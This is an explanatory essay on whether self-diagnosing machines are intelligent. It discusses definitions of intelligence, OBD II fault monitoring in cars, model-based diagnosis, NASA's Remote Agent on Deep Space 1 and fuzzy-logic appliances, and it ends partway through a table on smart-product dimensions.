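# Does software that diagnoses its own faults count as intelligent? The problem of defining machine intelligence

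## What is being asked when a self-diagnosing car is called intelligent

A device diagnoses itself when it detects, and sometimes locates, its own faults. Cars, boilers and washing machines do this with embedded software, which is built into a device to control it, such as the code in a car's engine computer. When a sensor reading strays outside the limits engineers chose, the software stores a fault code and may switch on a warning light. People have called such machines intelligent for decades. Whether they are depends on what intelligence is, which artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have never agreed on. The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a 2018 survey that found hundreds of definitions.

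Dave Morton argued in a chatbot forum thread, *What is intelligence* (2014), that most passenger cars of the previous 20 years fit the dictionary definition of intelligent. The engine control system gathers readings from many sensors, calculates how much fuel to supply, how far to advance the ignition timing and when to change gear, and runs diagnostics on itself. It also tracks some of the data over the long term and adapts to the driver's habits, the climate and engine wear. Morton called this "learning", and the quotation marks are his.

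Steve Meyer (2016), in *Machine Intelligence*, a column on the trade site The Robot Report, took the opposite view, though he was not answering Morton. He was criticizing claims about predictive maintenance, software that warns of a breakdown before it happens, and his main example was a monitor for ball bearings. Engineers record how bearings vibrate, work out how much noise precedes a failure, and set a threshold at that level. The finished monitor responds to the signal. Meyer argues that its apparent intelligence is human knowledge from decades of trial and error, and that the system "cannot exceed its programming". Neither man offers research or is an authority on intelligence, but both are useful because they state their positions so bluntly.

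### Four questions under one word

Morton and Meyer hardly disagree about any machine. Both describe sensors, stored values and a program that people wrote. Their disagreement is harder to identify because "is it intelligent?" can be a question about the word, what the machine can do, how it does it, or whether it experiences anything.

Morton is right about the word "intelligent". Merriam-Webster's first sense is about a high degree of mental capacity, but a later one reads "guided or controlled by a computer". Collins has a sense for computerized functions, "able to modify action in the light of ongoing events", which is nearly Morton's own description of the engine. But the computer sense in Merriam-Webster is easy to meet. A car with an engine computer would meet it even if someone deleted every diagnostic routine, so his argument doesn't depend on the self-diagnosis. More generally,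 as teaching notes from Grinnell College point out, one could settle whether computers are intelligent by tailoring the definition. According to a note on synonyms on the same Merriam-Webster page, "intelligent" stresses success in coping with new situations, which is much closer to what Meyer denies.

Tests can show what a machine can do, such as whether it catches a failing bearing or a fault that nobody foresaw. How it does this is a separate matter, since two programs can find the same fault, one by looking up a list and the other by working out which part must have failed. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes the same distinction when comparing machines with people. It defines human-like intelligence as thinking by processes comparable to those of people, and human-level intelligence as thinking as well as people do, by whatever process. The paper suggests that rival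 technical definitions may be answers to different questions that use the same word. Morton's evidence is nearly all about what the car does, while Meyer's complaint is largely about where the ability came from.

The question may also be about sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. A reply to Morton in *What is intelligence* shows how easily sentience can enter the discussion. The writer took a dictionary sense of "sentient", "responsive to or conscious of sense impressions", and observed that the "Check Engine Soon" light comes on in response to what the car's sensors pick up. He reasoned that the car is therefore responsive to its sense impressions, which is a sentient quality. But the "or" in that definition allows responsiveness alone to count, so even a doorbell would qualify because it responds to a finger. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *HARD FEELINGS*,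 describes the hard problem of consciousness as explaining how and why sentient organisms "FEEL rather than just DO", and everything on Morton's list is something the car does. Competence and feeling might occur separately, as in an animal that suffers badly but solves few problems, or a machine that solves many but feels nothing. Evidence that a car detects its own faults therefore bears on its competence, but not on whether it feels anything.

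### When a dispute is only about words

The philosopher William James told a story about a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. People in the story disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, though none of them is wrong about where the man or the squirrel was. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

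In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers uses the case to introduce a definition of verbal disputes. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. A dispute is substantive when something about the world remains at issue, and many disputes are partly verbal and partly substantive. A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair of people and substantive for another. Suppose two mechanics agree that an intelligent car is one that copes with unforeseen faults, but disagree about whether this car does. Their dispute is substantive, and they can settle it by testing the car.

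Chalmers's method of elimination is a practical test of whether a dispute is verbal. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose settlement would at least partly settle the original dispute. If they find none, the dispute was verbal.

If Morton and Meyer had to describe the car without the word "intelligent", they would presumably agree that the engine computer reads sensors, compares readings with stored values and adjusts the fuel, and that people wrote the program. They might still disagree about whether the car could cope with a fault that none of its engineers had thought of. Meyer holds that such a system cannot "spontaneously respond to some other problem", while Morton stresses that the car adapts as it goes. Someone could test this by breaking a car in an unusual way and watching what happens.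 If Morton expected the car to cope and Meyer did not, their dispute would be partly about what the car can do. It seems likelier that both would expect it to fail, since adjusting to a worn engine is itself something that engineers planned for, and then their dispute would be almost entirely about how to use the word "intelligent".

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers proposes the subscript gambit, which replaces the disputed word with two new ones, one for each side's meaning. Let intelligent₁ mean "adjusts what it does to what its sensors report" and intelligent₂ mean "solves problems that its makers did not foresee". Morton's cars are intelligent₁, and Meyer denies only that a maintenance system is intelligent₂, so both can be right. The more interesting question is whether anything people care about follows from either property.

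Chalmers allows one exception to his test. Some words may express concepts so basic that the issue cannot be stated without them. He thinks such cases are rare in English. "Intelligent" does not seem to be one of them, since people can say so much with "learn", "predict", "adapt" and "solve". "Feel" may be harder to do without, which is another reason to keep sentience separate from intelligence.

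The choice of word still matters. Chalmers points out that much can depend on whether an act counts as "murder" under a statute, or on what counts as delivery under a contract. Similarly, a law about AI systems has to either cover engine software or exclude it. Words that carry approval or blame also have effects. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the lack of an agreed concept of intelligence is more than a semantic problem for research, because it helps explain why people reach conflicting verdicts on the most advanced AI systems, with some weighing the achievements and others the limitations.

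### Reporting a meaning, assigning one, improving one

A definition of "intelligent" can serve one of several purposes, and the standard for judging it depends on the purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes these purposes. A descriptive definition has to fit existing usage, so a counterexample from usage counts against it. "Able to carry out mental operations such as arithmetic" fails this test because, as Wang notes, most people do not consider an ordinary sorting or calculating program intelligent.

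A stipulative definition simply assigns a meaning, and usage cannot refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. It is then certain that raimexes are rational, and nobody has learned anything about the world. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) comes close to this. It defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to generate further examples of the same concept. That is exact enough to write out as mathematics, and the paper does so, but a person who wonders about their car was hardly asking it. (A fault monitor would presumably do badly, since it sorts readings into acceptable and unacceptable and generates no new ones.)

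Between the two lies explication, the term of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose better. An explication keeps the central uses of a word and legislates about the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* sets out four tests that he proposed for the new concept:

- similarity: it preserves the intended uses of the old one, though considerable differences are allowable;
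- exactness: clear rules govern its use, if possible within a precise language;
- fruitfulness: it helps people to state laws or to connect one theory with another;
- simplicity: it is as simple as the other tests permit.

Carnap's own example was the word "fish", which in everyday speech once covered whales. Biologists excluded whales because the narrower concept was more useful, giving up some similarity to everyday usage for greater fruitfulness. All four tests are matters of degree, and several explications of one word can exist together for different purposes. Carnap concluded that it makes no good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes him on this and uses his tests to compare how satisfactory different definitions of intelligence are.

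Wang had already worked out what each test requires of a definition of intelligence. For similarity, the definition must apply to a normal human being, since the concept began with humans, but it must not rule out animal or machine intelligence in advance or be so broad that everything qualifies. He sets aside the commercial use of "intelligent" to mean "better" or "more powerful". Exactness rules out defining the word through equally vague ones, such as "mind" or "thinking". With a fruitful definition, researchers can identify which features of human intelligence they need to reproduce and which they can leave out. He values simplicity because a simpler concept is easier to use.

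The dictionary senses under which the car counts as intelligent do poorly against these requirements. "Controlled by a computer" is simple and fairly exact, but no human meets it, so it fails Wang's first requirement. "Able to modify action in the light of ongoing events" does better if we drop the restriction to computerized functions, because people then meet it. Every thermostat meets it too, and people disagree about whether that makes the definition too broad.

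The tests can also conflict, since a simpler definition may be less fruitful. Wang concedes that each researcher decides subjectively how much weight to give each test. Two careful researchers can therefore choose different definitions without either making a mistake. He rightly does not infer that all definitions are equally good, because one can still do better than another on a particular test, or on all of them.

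The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept in this way is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, so a problem that disappears when it is worded more precisely was never a real one. For the car, the more precise question is more useful to a driver who wants to know whether to trust the warning light with an unusual fault. But a driver who wonders whether the car has anything like a mind may feel, with some justification, that a definition based on sensors and adjustments doesn't address their question.

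### Why yes or no may be the wrong answer

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote *Basic Questions* (2007), a set of questions and answers for the general public. In it he considers whether intelligence is a single thing, so that a machine either is intelligent or isn't. He answers no. Intelligence involves many mechanisms, and researchers have learned how to make computers carry out only some of them. A program can perform impressively on a task that needs only well-understood mechanisms, and McCarthy would call such a program "somewhat intelligent".

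McCarthy defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and adds that it comes in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines. The differences in kind matter as much as those in degree. A contributor to *What is intelligence* proposed a single scale from unintelligent to intelligent, which improves on a yes-or-no answer but requires a single thing to measure. McCarthy illustrates the problem with digit span, the length of the number sequence that a person can repeat back. In children it correlates well with other intellectual abilities, but for a computer the task is trivial and indicates nothing about its other abilities. A car's engine computer has similarly uneven abilities. It checks sensor readings faster than any mechanic and without tiring, but can do almost nothing else.

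The standard term for such a lopsided system is narrow, meaning that it performs only the task, or the small set of tasks, that its makers built it for. General intelligence is competence across many different tasks, including some that nobody specifically prepared the system for. Meyer complains that a self-driving car's behaviour is narrow in this sense, because it can steer through traffic but will not decide on its own to fetch a case of beer. Wang quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1976 described general intelligent action as behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to the environment "in any real situation", within some limits of speed and complexity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, though it too has competing definitions. Someone can consistently hold that a fault monitor has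 a little narrow intelligence but no general intelligence.

### Four systems to test a definition on

The easiest way to judge a proposed criterion of intelligence is to see which machines it counts as intelligent. Four systems are useful for this: a thermostat, an AI model, and two systems that diagnose faults by different methods. Most people would place the thermostat and the AI model far apart, with the other two between them.

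- A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when it is warm enough. It senses and acts, and it diagnoses nothing.
- A car's fault monitor is a routine that compares sensor readings with limits from its engineers and stores a code when a reading exceeds them. The set of monitors that the law requires in a car goes by the name on-board diagnostics (OBD).
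- A model-based diagnoser works from a description of how the parts of its own hardware should behave. When the hardware behaves differently, the program reasons back to the parts whose failure would explain the difference, without a list of known faults.
- A general-purpose AI model of 2026 converses, writes software and solves problems in many fields, including tasks that nobody specifically built it for. Finding faults in the computers it runs on is not its job.

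## How machines diagnose their own faults

A car's fault monitor and a model-based diagnoser can do the same job in almost entirely different ways. The monitor relies on preset limits, while the diagnoser relies on a description of its hardware. Some newer detectors use neither method and learn from recordings what normal or faulty behaviour looks like.

### From a misfire to a warning light

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) wrote the rules that shaped self-diagnosis in American cars. Its first set, which began with the 1988 model year, covered only a few parts. Its successor, OBD II, covers almost every component that can affect emissions and has applied to all new gasoline cars since the 1996 model year. The rules were meant to reduce smog. CARB's *On-Board Diagnostic II (OBD II) Systems Fact Sheet* estimates that malfunctions cause about half of all emissions from late-model vehicles.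 The cars already had computers, so manufacturers mostly had to add software. In 1996 the federal government put the average cost at $61 per car.

One fault that OBD II must detect is a misfire, in which the fuel in a cylinder fails to burn. The unburnt fuel passes into the exhaust, where it can overheat and ruin the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust gases. The usual monitor detects a misfire indirectly, from the speed of the crankshaft, which the pistons turn.

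In a four-cylinder engine running at 3,000 revolutions per minute, the crankshaft turns 50 times a second and two cylinders fire during each turn, so one should fire every 10 milliseconds. The computer times these intervals using a sensor beside a toothed wheel on the crankshaft. Each firing pushes the shaft, so if one cylinder fails to fire, the shaft slows slightly and the next interval lasts longer, perhaps 10.2 milliseconds. If the engineers have set the limit at 10.1, the software counts one misfire. It identifies which cylinder was due to fire from the shaft's position.

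Real limits are more complicated because a healthy engine runs less evenly at some speeds than at others. *Misfire Detection by Evaluating Crankshaft Speed* (1993), an engineering paper on complying with OBD II, presents a method that calculates a roughness value from the crankshaft's acceleration at every combustion and compares it with a threshold that depends on speed and load. A BMW manual reproduced by Auto Repairs HQ describes a stored table of limits that also accounts for coolant temperature. If a cylinder's readings exceed the limit for a set number of combustion cycles, the computer stores a fault for that cylinder.

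Any engine may misfire occasionally, so the rules are about rates. CARB's *Proposed Regulation Order*, the 2015 text of the OBD II rule, requires two separate counts:

- Over 200 revolutions, the software looks for misfires frequent enough to damage the catalytic converter. The manufacturer works out this percentage for each speed and load, but never has to set the limit below 5%.
- Over 1,000 revolutions, it looks for misfires frequent enough to push emissions past a legal threshold. Here the manufacturer never has to go below 1%.

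In the example engine, 200 revolutions take 4 seconds and contain 400 firings, so a 5% limit allows 20 misfires. A thousand revolutions take 20 seconds and contain 2,000 firings, so a 1% limit also allows 20. The same number of misfires can therefore endanger the converter or only make the exhaust dirtier, depending on how close together they occur.

The two counts appear in GM's *1996MY Metro 1.0L*, a table of the monitors in a small car from the first year of OBD II. Misfire codes P0301 to P0303 each cover one of the three cylinders, and P0300 covers misfires not confined to one cylinder. The table also lists seven sensors that must be working for the misfire monitor to run, including those for coolant temperature and vehicle speed, so the misfire test depends on other tests having found nothing wrong.

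Something other than a misfire can cause a slow interval. A rough road, for example, jolts the wheels, and the jolts travel back through the transmission to the crankshaft. CARB lets manufacturers apply to suspend the monitor on rough roads, during manual gear changes and while traction control is active, if they show that it would otherwise report misfires that did not happen. The engineers therefore have to anticipate both the fault and the other conditions that produce the same signal.

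### Why the light usually waits for a second trip

The software stores a pending fault code after the 1,000-revolution count exceeds its limit enough times in one trip, usually up to four. The warning light stays off at this stage. If the same thing happens on the next trip, or on the next one under similar conditions, the software stores a confirmed code and must switch the light on within ten seconds.

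Waiting for a second detection reduces false warnings. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of trips and trips are independent, the chance of false alarms on two given consecutive trips is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. A driver who makes 1,000 trips a year would see about ten false warnings under a one-trip rule, but only one every ten years or so under a two-trip rule. Real trips are not independent, since many people drive the same potholed road every morning. If one false alarm raises the chance of another on the next trip to 20%, the rate for the pair is 0.2%, a much smaller improvement. Waiting also makes the monitor slower to catch real faults. A fault that it detects on 90% of trips has only an 81% chance of being detected on both of the first two.

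When a misfire could destroy the catalytic converter, the light blinks once a second during the first trip for as long as the misfiring continues, because waiting could be expensive. CARB's rule also prevents an easy drive from erasing evidence of a fault that appears only in harder driving. The software records the engine's speed, load and warm-up state at the first misfire, and a clean trip erases the pending code only if it included similar conditions. If no such trip occurs, the code may lapse after 80 trips.

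Mechanics need more than the fault code, so the car's computer also saves a "freeze frame", a record of operating conditions when it detected the malfunction. Under CARB's *Proposed Regulation Order, OBD II Regulation* (2021), cars using a newer communication standard keep two freeze frames for a fault, one from the first detection and one that the software updates when the fault returns.

A car's fault memory might be empty because the car is healthy, or because its owner recently disconnected the battery, erasing it. Readiness indicators distinguish the two cases by recording which checks have finished since the memory was last cleared. A car with too many unfinished checks fails California's emissions inspection, even if nothing is wrong with it, and the usual remedy is to drive normally for about a week. For most cars from the 2000 model year onwards, the state's inspectors read the car's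 own diagnosis and no longer measure tailpipe emissions.

CARB also sets a minimum for how often some monitors must run in everyday driving. In the 2021 text, the catalytic converter's monitor must achieve a ratio of 0.336, or about one completed check for every three qualifying trips. The figures change over time. The misfire limits above come from the 2015 text, and CARB's *OBD II Regulations and Rulemaking* lists later amendments that took effect in November 2022 and a further hearing in November 2025.

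### A leak and a loose fuel cap

OBD II must also find leaks of fuel vapour. CARB's text has one test for leaks equivalent to a hole 0.040 inches (about 1 millimetre) in diameter and another for 0.020 inches. Ford's *2015 MY OBD System Operation Summary for Gasoline Engines* (2014) lists a different method for each. For the larger hole, the car draws a partial vacuum in the sealed fuel system and measures how well it holds. For the smaller one, it uses the natural pressure changes in a sealed tank after the engine stops. The summary is 282 pages long and covers one model year of Ford's gasoline engines.

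Either test can detect a leak but may not identify its cause, because a cracked hose, a stuck valve and a missing fuel cap may all produce the same pressure curve. Many cars nevertheless have a separate code, P0457, for a leak that probably comes from a loose or missing cap. CARB does not require systems to identify the cap as the cause, but if a system can, the manufacturer may use a dedicated fuel-cap warning and leave the general light off.

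To trace the leak to the cap, the software needs information that the pressure test does not supply. An engineer might write a rule telling it to report the cap if a large leak appears just after the fuel level has risen. This is a good rule because people often forget to tighten the cap after refuelling. But that explanation came from the engineer, and the program contains only the rule. If a hose split while the driver was filling the tank, the software would wrongly report the cap.

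### Reasoning from a description of the parts

In 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published two papers about programs that work out such explanations for themselves. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, contrasts this approach with systems built from human experts' rules of thumb. His example is MYCIN, a medical program that drew on physicians' experience of infections. The fuel-cap rule is of this type, because it links a symptom to a likely cause and represents very little of how the fuel system works. Diagnosis from first principles uses only a description of the device's design and observations of what the device is doing.

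Reiter defines the problem in logic, using five ideas:

- The **system description** states how the parts connect and how each one behaves if it is not abnormal.
- The **components** are the parts that could be at fault.
- The **observations** are the measured inputs and outputs.
- A **conflict** is a set of components that cannot all be working normally, given the description and the observations.
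- A **diagnosis** is a minimal set of components whose failure, with every other component working, is consistent with the description and the observations.

Written out, with AB(c) for "component c is abnormal", a set Δ is a diagnosis if it is a minimal set for which the following statements do not contradict one another:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c is in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is not in Δ}

SD is the system description, OBS the observations, and ¬ means "not". A set of parts assumed to be broken is minimal if the contradiction returns when any part is removed from the set. Without this requirement, one could eliminate almost any contradiction by declaring every part broken. A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest, so one diagnosis may name a single part while another names two.

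de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, work through a small circuit that had already become a standard example. It has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. With the chosen inputs, each multiplier should output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, while A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should show 12. In fact A1 shows 10 and A2 shows 12.

The first conflict is {M1, M2, A1}. If all three worked, A1 would show 12, but it shows 10.

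The other conflict is less obvious because it involves the output that looks correct. Suppose M1 and A1 are working. M1 then supplies 6, and since A1 shows 10, M2 must be supplying 4. If M3 and A2 are also working, A2 should show 4 + 6 = 10. But it shows 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict.

Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one member of every conflict. M1 belongs to both conflicts, so M1 alone is a diagnosis, and so is A1 alone. M2 belongs only to the first, so it needs a partner from the second, which can be M3 or A2. (Pairing M2 with M1 or A1 would also cover both conflicts, but M2 would then be superfluous.) This leaves four minimal diagnoses, each with its own account of what is happening inside the circuit:

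| Broken parts | M1 outputs | M2 outputs | M3 outputs | The adders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | both add correctly |
| A1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | A1 shows 10 when it should show 12 |
| M2 and M3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | both add correctly |
| M2 and A2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | A2 shows 12 when it should show 10 |

In the last two rows, one fault hides another. The program needs only a description of correct multiplication, correct addition and the wiring, and nobody gave it a list with entries like "M2 reads low while M3 reads high".

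The General Diagnostic Engine, the program de Kleer and Williams built, also chooses what to measure next. If each part independently has a 1% chance of failing, and only the four minimal diagnoses are considered, a double fault is 99 times less likely than a single one. M1 and A1 then have a probability of 49.5% each, and the two pairs 0.5% each. Measuring M2's output would be nearly useless, since it should be 6 under both of the likely diagnoses. Measuring M1's output would distinguish them, because a reading of 4 would indicate a fault in M1, while a reading of 6 would make A1 the most likely fault.

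The engine calculates entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and picks the measurement that should leave the least entropy. In this example, the uncertainty starts at about 1.08 bits. Measuring M2's output would leave an average of 1.00, while measuring M1's would leave 0.08.

### What the description leaves out

A model-based diagnoser can find combinations of faults that nobody listed, but only if its description of the device can represent them. If the description of the circuit cannot represent a short between two wires, the program will attribute the effects of a short to the multipliers and adders. De Kleer and Williams state that troubleshooting assumes the model is correct, so every mismatch is treated as a fault in the device. In science, a mismatch is instead treated as evidence against the theory. If an engineer has drawn the wiring wrongly, a program that only troubleshoots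 will keep diagnosing faults in parts that work.

Their 1987 diagnostic engine also assumed that parts do not change their behaviour over time, which excludes intermittent faults such as an occasional misfire. The simple counter in a car handles such misfires easily.

The search can also become very large. Five components allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of working and broken parts, and 50 allow more than a thousand trillion. De Kleer and Williams keep the search manageable by storing only the minimal conflicts and minimal diagnoses. Reiter points out that no procedure can always determine whether a set of statements in unrestricted first-order logic is consistent, although one can for switching circuits and many other practical systems.

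These limitations help explain why manufacturers often kept hand-written rules. Someone has to write the model and revise it whenever the design changes, and an engine is much harder to describe than a multiplier. Its parts wear gradually, so the model has to specify how much deviation is still normal, and engineers still have to set the limits that the model was supposed to replace. A threshold test needs very little computing power, and a technician can check it by hand. Regulation also favors such tests, since CARB's rule covers the car system by system and requires manufacturers to document the limits they chose. Where the likely faults are well known and the same design sells in the millions, writing a rule for each fault can be cheaper.

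### A spacecraft that diagnosed itself

A spacecraft is a better customer for model-based diagnosis, because it is a single machine that no mechanic can reach. In May 1999 NASA gave an AI program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe that it had launched the previous October to test new technologies. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands. Remote Agent received goals and worked out the commands on board. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe three main parts:

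- a planner, which turned goals into a schedule of activities;
- an executive, which broke the activities down into commands and checked their progress;
- Livingstone, a model-based program that inferred the state of the spacecraft's devices from the commands and the incoming data, and recommended a recovery when something failed.

All this had to run on a 20-megahertz processor, of which the experiment could use up to 45%, and in 32 megabytes of memory.

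Real faults could not be scheduled, so the team testing Remote Agent simulated failures that looked real to the software. During the first run, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent could not switch the camera off, so it abandoned its plan and made a new one that allowed for the power the camera was using. Three more simulated failures followed in a later run, according to Space Daily's *HAL Gets Straight A's* (1999), a reprint of a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Remote Agent restored an electronics unit by reactivating it, recognized that a sensor was giving a false reading, and switched to another set of thrusters when one would not fire.

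Marc Rayman, the deputy mission manager, compared the electronics and sensor failures to a car's engine warning light, which can come on because of a problem with the engine or with the sensor. Reiter's definitions show how a program can tell these apart. Suppose the software has commanded a switch to close, but the switch's position sensor reads "open". The switch and the sensor cannot both be working. A power meter can help identify the fault. If it shows current flowing through the switch, its reading conflicts with the position sensor's, so at least one of them is wrong. The only single fault that explains all the readings is then a broken position sensor. If the meter shows no current, the only single fault that explains them is a broken switch.

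Cars use simpler versions of this reasoning, such as the "rationality" diagnostics in CARB's rule, which test whether a sensor's reading is plausible given the other information available. An engineer designs each comparison in the car, whereas Livingstone could derive its comparisons from one general model.

A real fault, not one of the simulated ones, stopped the first run. Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May. At about 7 the next morning the team noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was in no danger, and the team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information before stopping the experiment. By then Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives.

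The cause was a timing error in the executive. Two threads, parts of the program that run side by side, were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains the pattern using a similar error elsewhere in the executive. A thread checks whether anything has happened, finds that nothing has, and prepares to sleep until the next signal. If the signal arrives between the check and the sleep, the thread misses it and keeps waiting. The remedy is to put the check and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

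The press release credits Remote Agent with supplying "all the clues" for the diagnosis, and quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of its developers, as saying that it provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. The technical accounts credit the software with less. Havelund and colleagues say the experiment team traced the error to the executive's code by late Tuesday afternoon. Both versions can be true if the software supplied data about its own state and people found the mistake. Livingstone was designed to infer the condition of the spacecraft. Nothing in the technical accounts suggests that it had a model of the executive's threads, and without one it could not have identified them as the broken part.

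Havelund and colleagues also found the error, without contact with the people debugging it. They picked out a suspicious piece of code by eye, rewrote it as a simplified model, and ran a model checker, a tool that tries every order in which the threads could take turns. Ordinary testing is poor at finding such errors, and this one had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level tests, because it needed an unlikely coincidence of timing. Two years earlier, the same group had found an error of exactly the same form in another part of the executive and had recommended a critical section there.

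The team wrote a correction within hours, but mission managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. They instead approved a new six-hour run with the old code, since the error was unlikely to recur in so short a time. That run completed the remaining objectives on Friday, 21 May. During the run, some supporting software unexpectedly failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state, so Remote Agent stopped the engine's start-up sequence. Nayak and colleagues consider this the correct response to the available information, but it left the program with an incorrect record of the spacecraft's condition, which turned out to be harmless.

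### Learning what a fault looks like

Engineers can also train a detector on data instead of writing the limits or the model. For misfires, they could run an engine on a test stand, cut the spark to chosen cylinders, and record the crankshaft intervals with a label for each firing. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The trained network may rely on a pattern that spans many intervals, such as the way a jolt from the road dies away, which would be hard to capture in a single threshold. It still recognizes only the kinds of fault that someone recorded and labelled.

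Serious faults are rare and examples of them are expensive to collect, so another approach is to train a model only on data from healthy machines. One such model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. After training on healthy vehicles, it reconstructs healthy readings well, so a large error on new readings suggests that something has changed. It can respond to a fault that nobody foresaw, but it may respond just as strongly to towing a trailer or an unusually cold morning. It also shows only that the readings are abnormal. Finding out which part is responsible requires another method, such as a set of rules or a model of the hardware.

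This kind of training differs from the adaptive fuel correction in an ordinary engine computer, which adjusts quantities that engineers defined in advance and does not learn to recognize faults. People still make important choices about a learned detector, including which data it trains on, how large an error should trigger a warning, and how to test it. A careless test can overstate how well the detector works. If recordings from the same car appear in both the training and test data, the detector may do well by recognizing that car, and then do badly on others.

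High accuracy can mislead too, because faults are so uncommon. If one trip in 1,000 involves a fault, a detector that catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy trips would catch 99 of the 100 faults in 100,000 trips and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of its warnings would be real. Requiring two detections on successive trips, as OBD II generally does, would raise that share to about 91%, provided that the fault persisted and the errors on different trips were independent. The errors would not be independent for a car that tows a trailer every day.

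## Why appliances and cars are called intelligent

When engineers call a device intelligent, they usually mean that it has a processor that reads sensors and adjusts what the device does. The word is a handy way to distinguish a new product from an older one without a chip, and using it doesn't imply any view about minds. Sellers like it because it suggests that the product can do more. Buyers rarely object, since people easily start talking about devices as if they had beliefs. However, people also tend to stop calling an ability intelligent once machines have it, a habit known as the AI effect.

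The engineering sense applies to bad behaviour as well as good. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. Pont (2015), in *“Smarter” cars, unintended acceleration*, describes these cars as "smart enough" to work out what was happening. The software read sensors, applied a program and adjusted the engine, as any engine controller does. Pont also thinks most definitions of AI would include Tesla's Autopilot, which could park the car and change lanes.

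### Six rules for a washing machine

Around 1990, Japanese manufacturers began selling appliances that used fuzzy logic. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, instead of only true or false. For example, water in a washing machine can be 0.7 "clear" and 0.3 "normal".

*Washing machine* (Kondoh, Abe and Terai, 1993), a US patent based on Japanese applications from 1989, describes how a machine from Matsushita, the maker of Panasonic products, could set its washing time by measuring how cloudy the water becomes. A lamp and a light detector face each other across the drain outlet. As dirt leaves the clothes, the water becomes cloudier and less light gets through, until the reading levels off. The machine then records how much light still gets through, which indicates how dirty the clothes were, and how long the reading took to level off, which indicates how stubborn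 the dirt is.

Earlier machines had such sensors too, but set the washing time with a simple formula in which dirtier water meant a longer wash. The inventors thought the right time depended largely on a user's intuition and experience, which they found hard to express as a formula. They instead wrote six rules, one for each combination of three levels of clarity and two times for the clarity to level off. If it levels off quickly, the remaining wash is very short for clear water, short for normal water and long for murky water. If the water is clear but took a long time to level off, the remaining wash is also short.

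Suppose that the reading levelled off quickly and that the water is 0.7 clear and 0.3 normal. The rule for a "very short" wash then has a weight of 0.7, and the rule for a "short" wash has a weight of 0.3. (When both conditions of a rule hold only partly, its weight is the smaller figure.) If "very short" means 2 more minutes and "short" means 4, the machine washes for 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 more minutes. With a sharp boundary between clear and normal water, the time would jump from 2 minutes to 4 as the reading crossed it. The patent's main version averages overlapping curves, but the inventors also allow single numbers like these.

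A second design in the patent strengthens the water flow when the dirt seems hard to remove and weakens it once the dirt starts to come off, to spare the cloth. Kondoh and colleagues hoped that rules drawn from everyday experience would give the machine "a touch of humanity". The rules stay the same however many loads the machine washes. Fuzzy rice cookers similarly adjusted the heat according to temperature readings.

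Fuzzy logic was soon called artificial intelligence. At a workshop in November 1990, Togai (1990) showed slides with his company's slogan, "Artificial intelligence on a chip", and a list of Japanese uses of fuzzy logic, including camera focusing, elevators and the Sendai subway. Matsushita also made "neuro-fuzzy" appliances, which combined fuzzy rules with neural networks. *Fuzzy Home Appliances and Neuro-Fuzzy Home Appliances Produced by Matsushita Electric Industrial* (Fujiwara, Wakami and Hayashi, 2018) is a retrospective on both the fuzzy and neuro-fuzzy appliances.

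### Seven dimensions of a smart product

Marketing researchers have tried to make the everyday sense of "smart" precise enough to measure. Rijsdijk and Hultink (2009), in *How Today’s Consumers Perceive Tomorrow’s Smart Products*, use seven dimensions, and a product is smarter the more of them it has and the further it goes on each. A car's fault monitor does poorly:

| Dimension | Meaning | Does a fault monitor have it? |
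|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | pursues a goal without the user's help | partly: it runs unattended, but only reports |
| Adaptability | improves its fit with its surroundings over time | no: engineers fix its limits in advance |
| Reactivity | responds directly to changes around it | yes |
| Multifunctionality | performs several functions | no, although the car's computer does |
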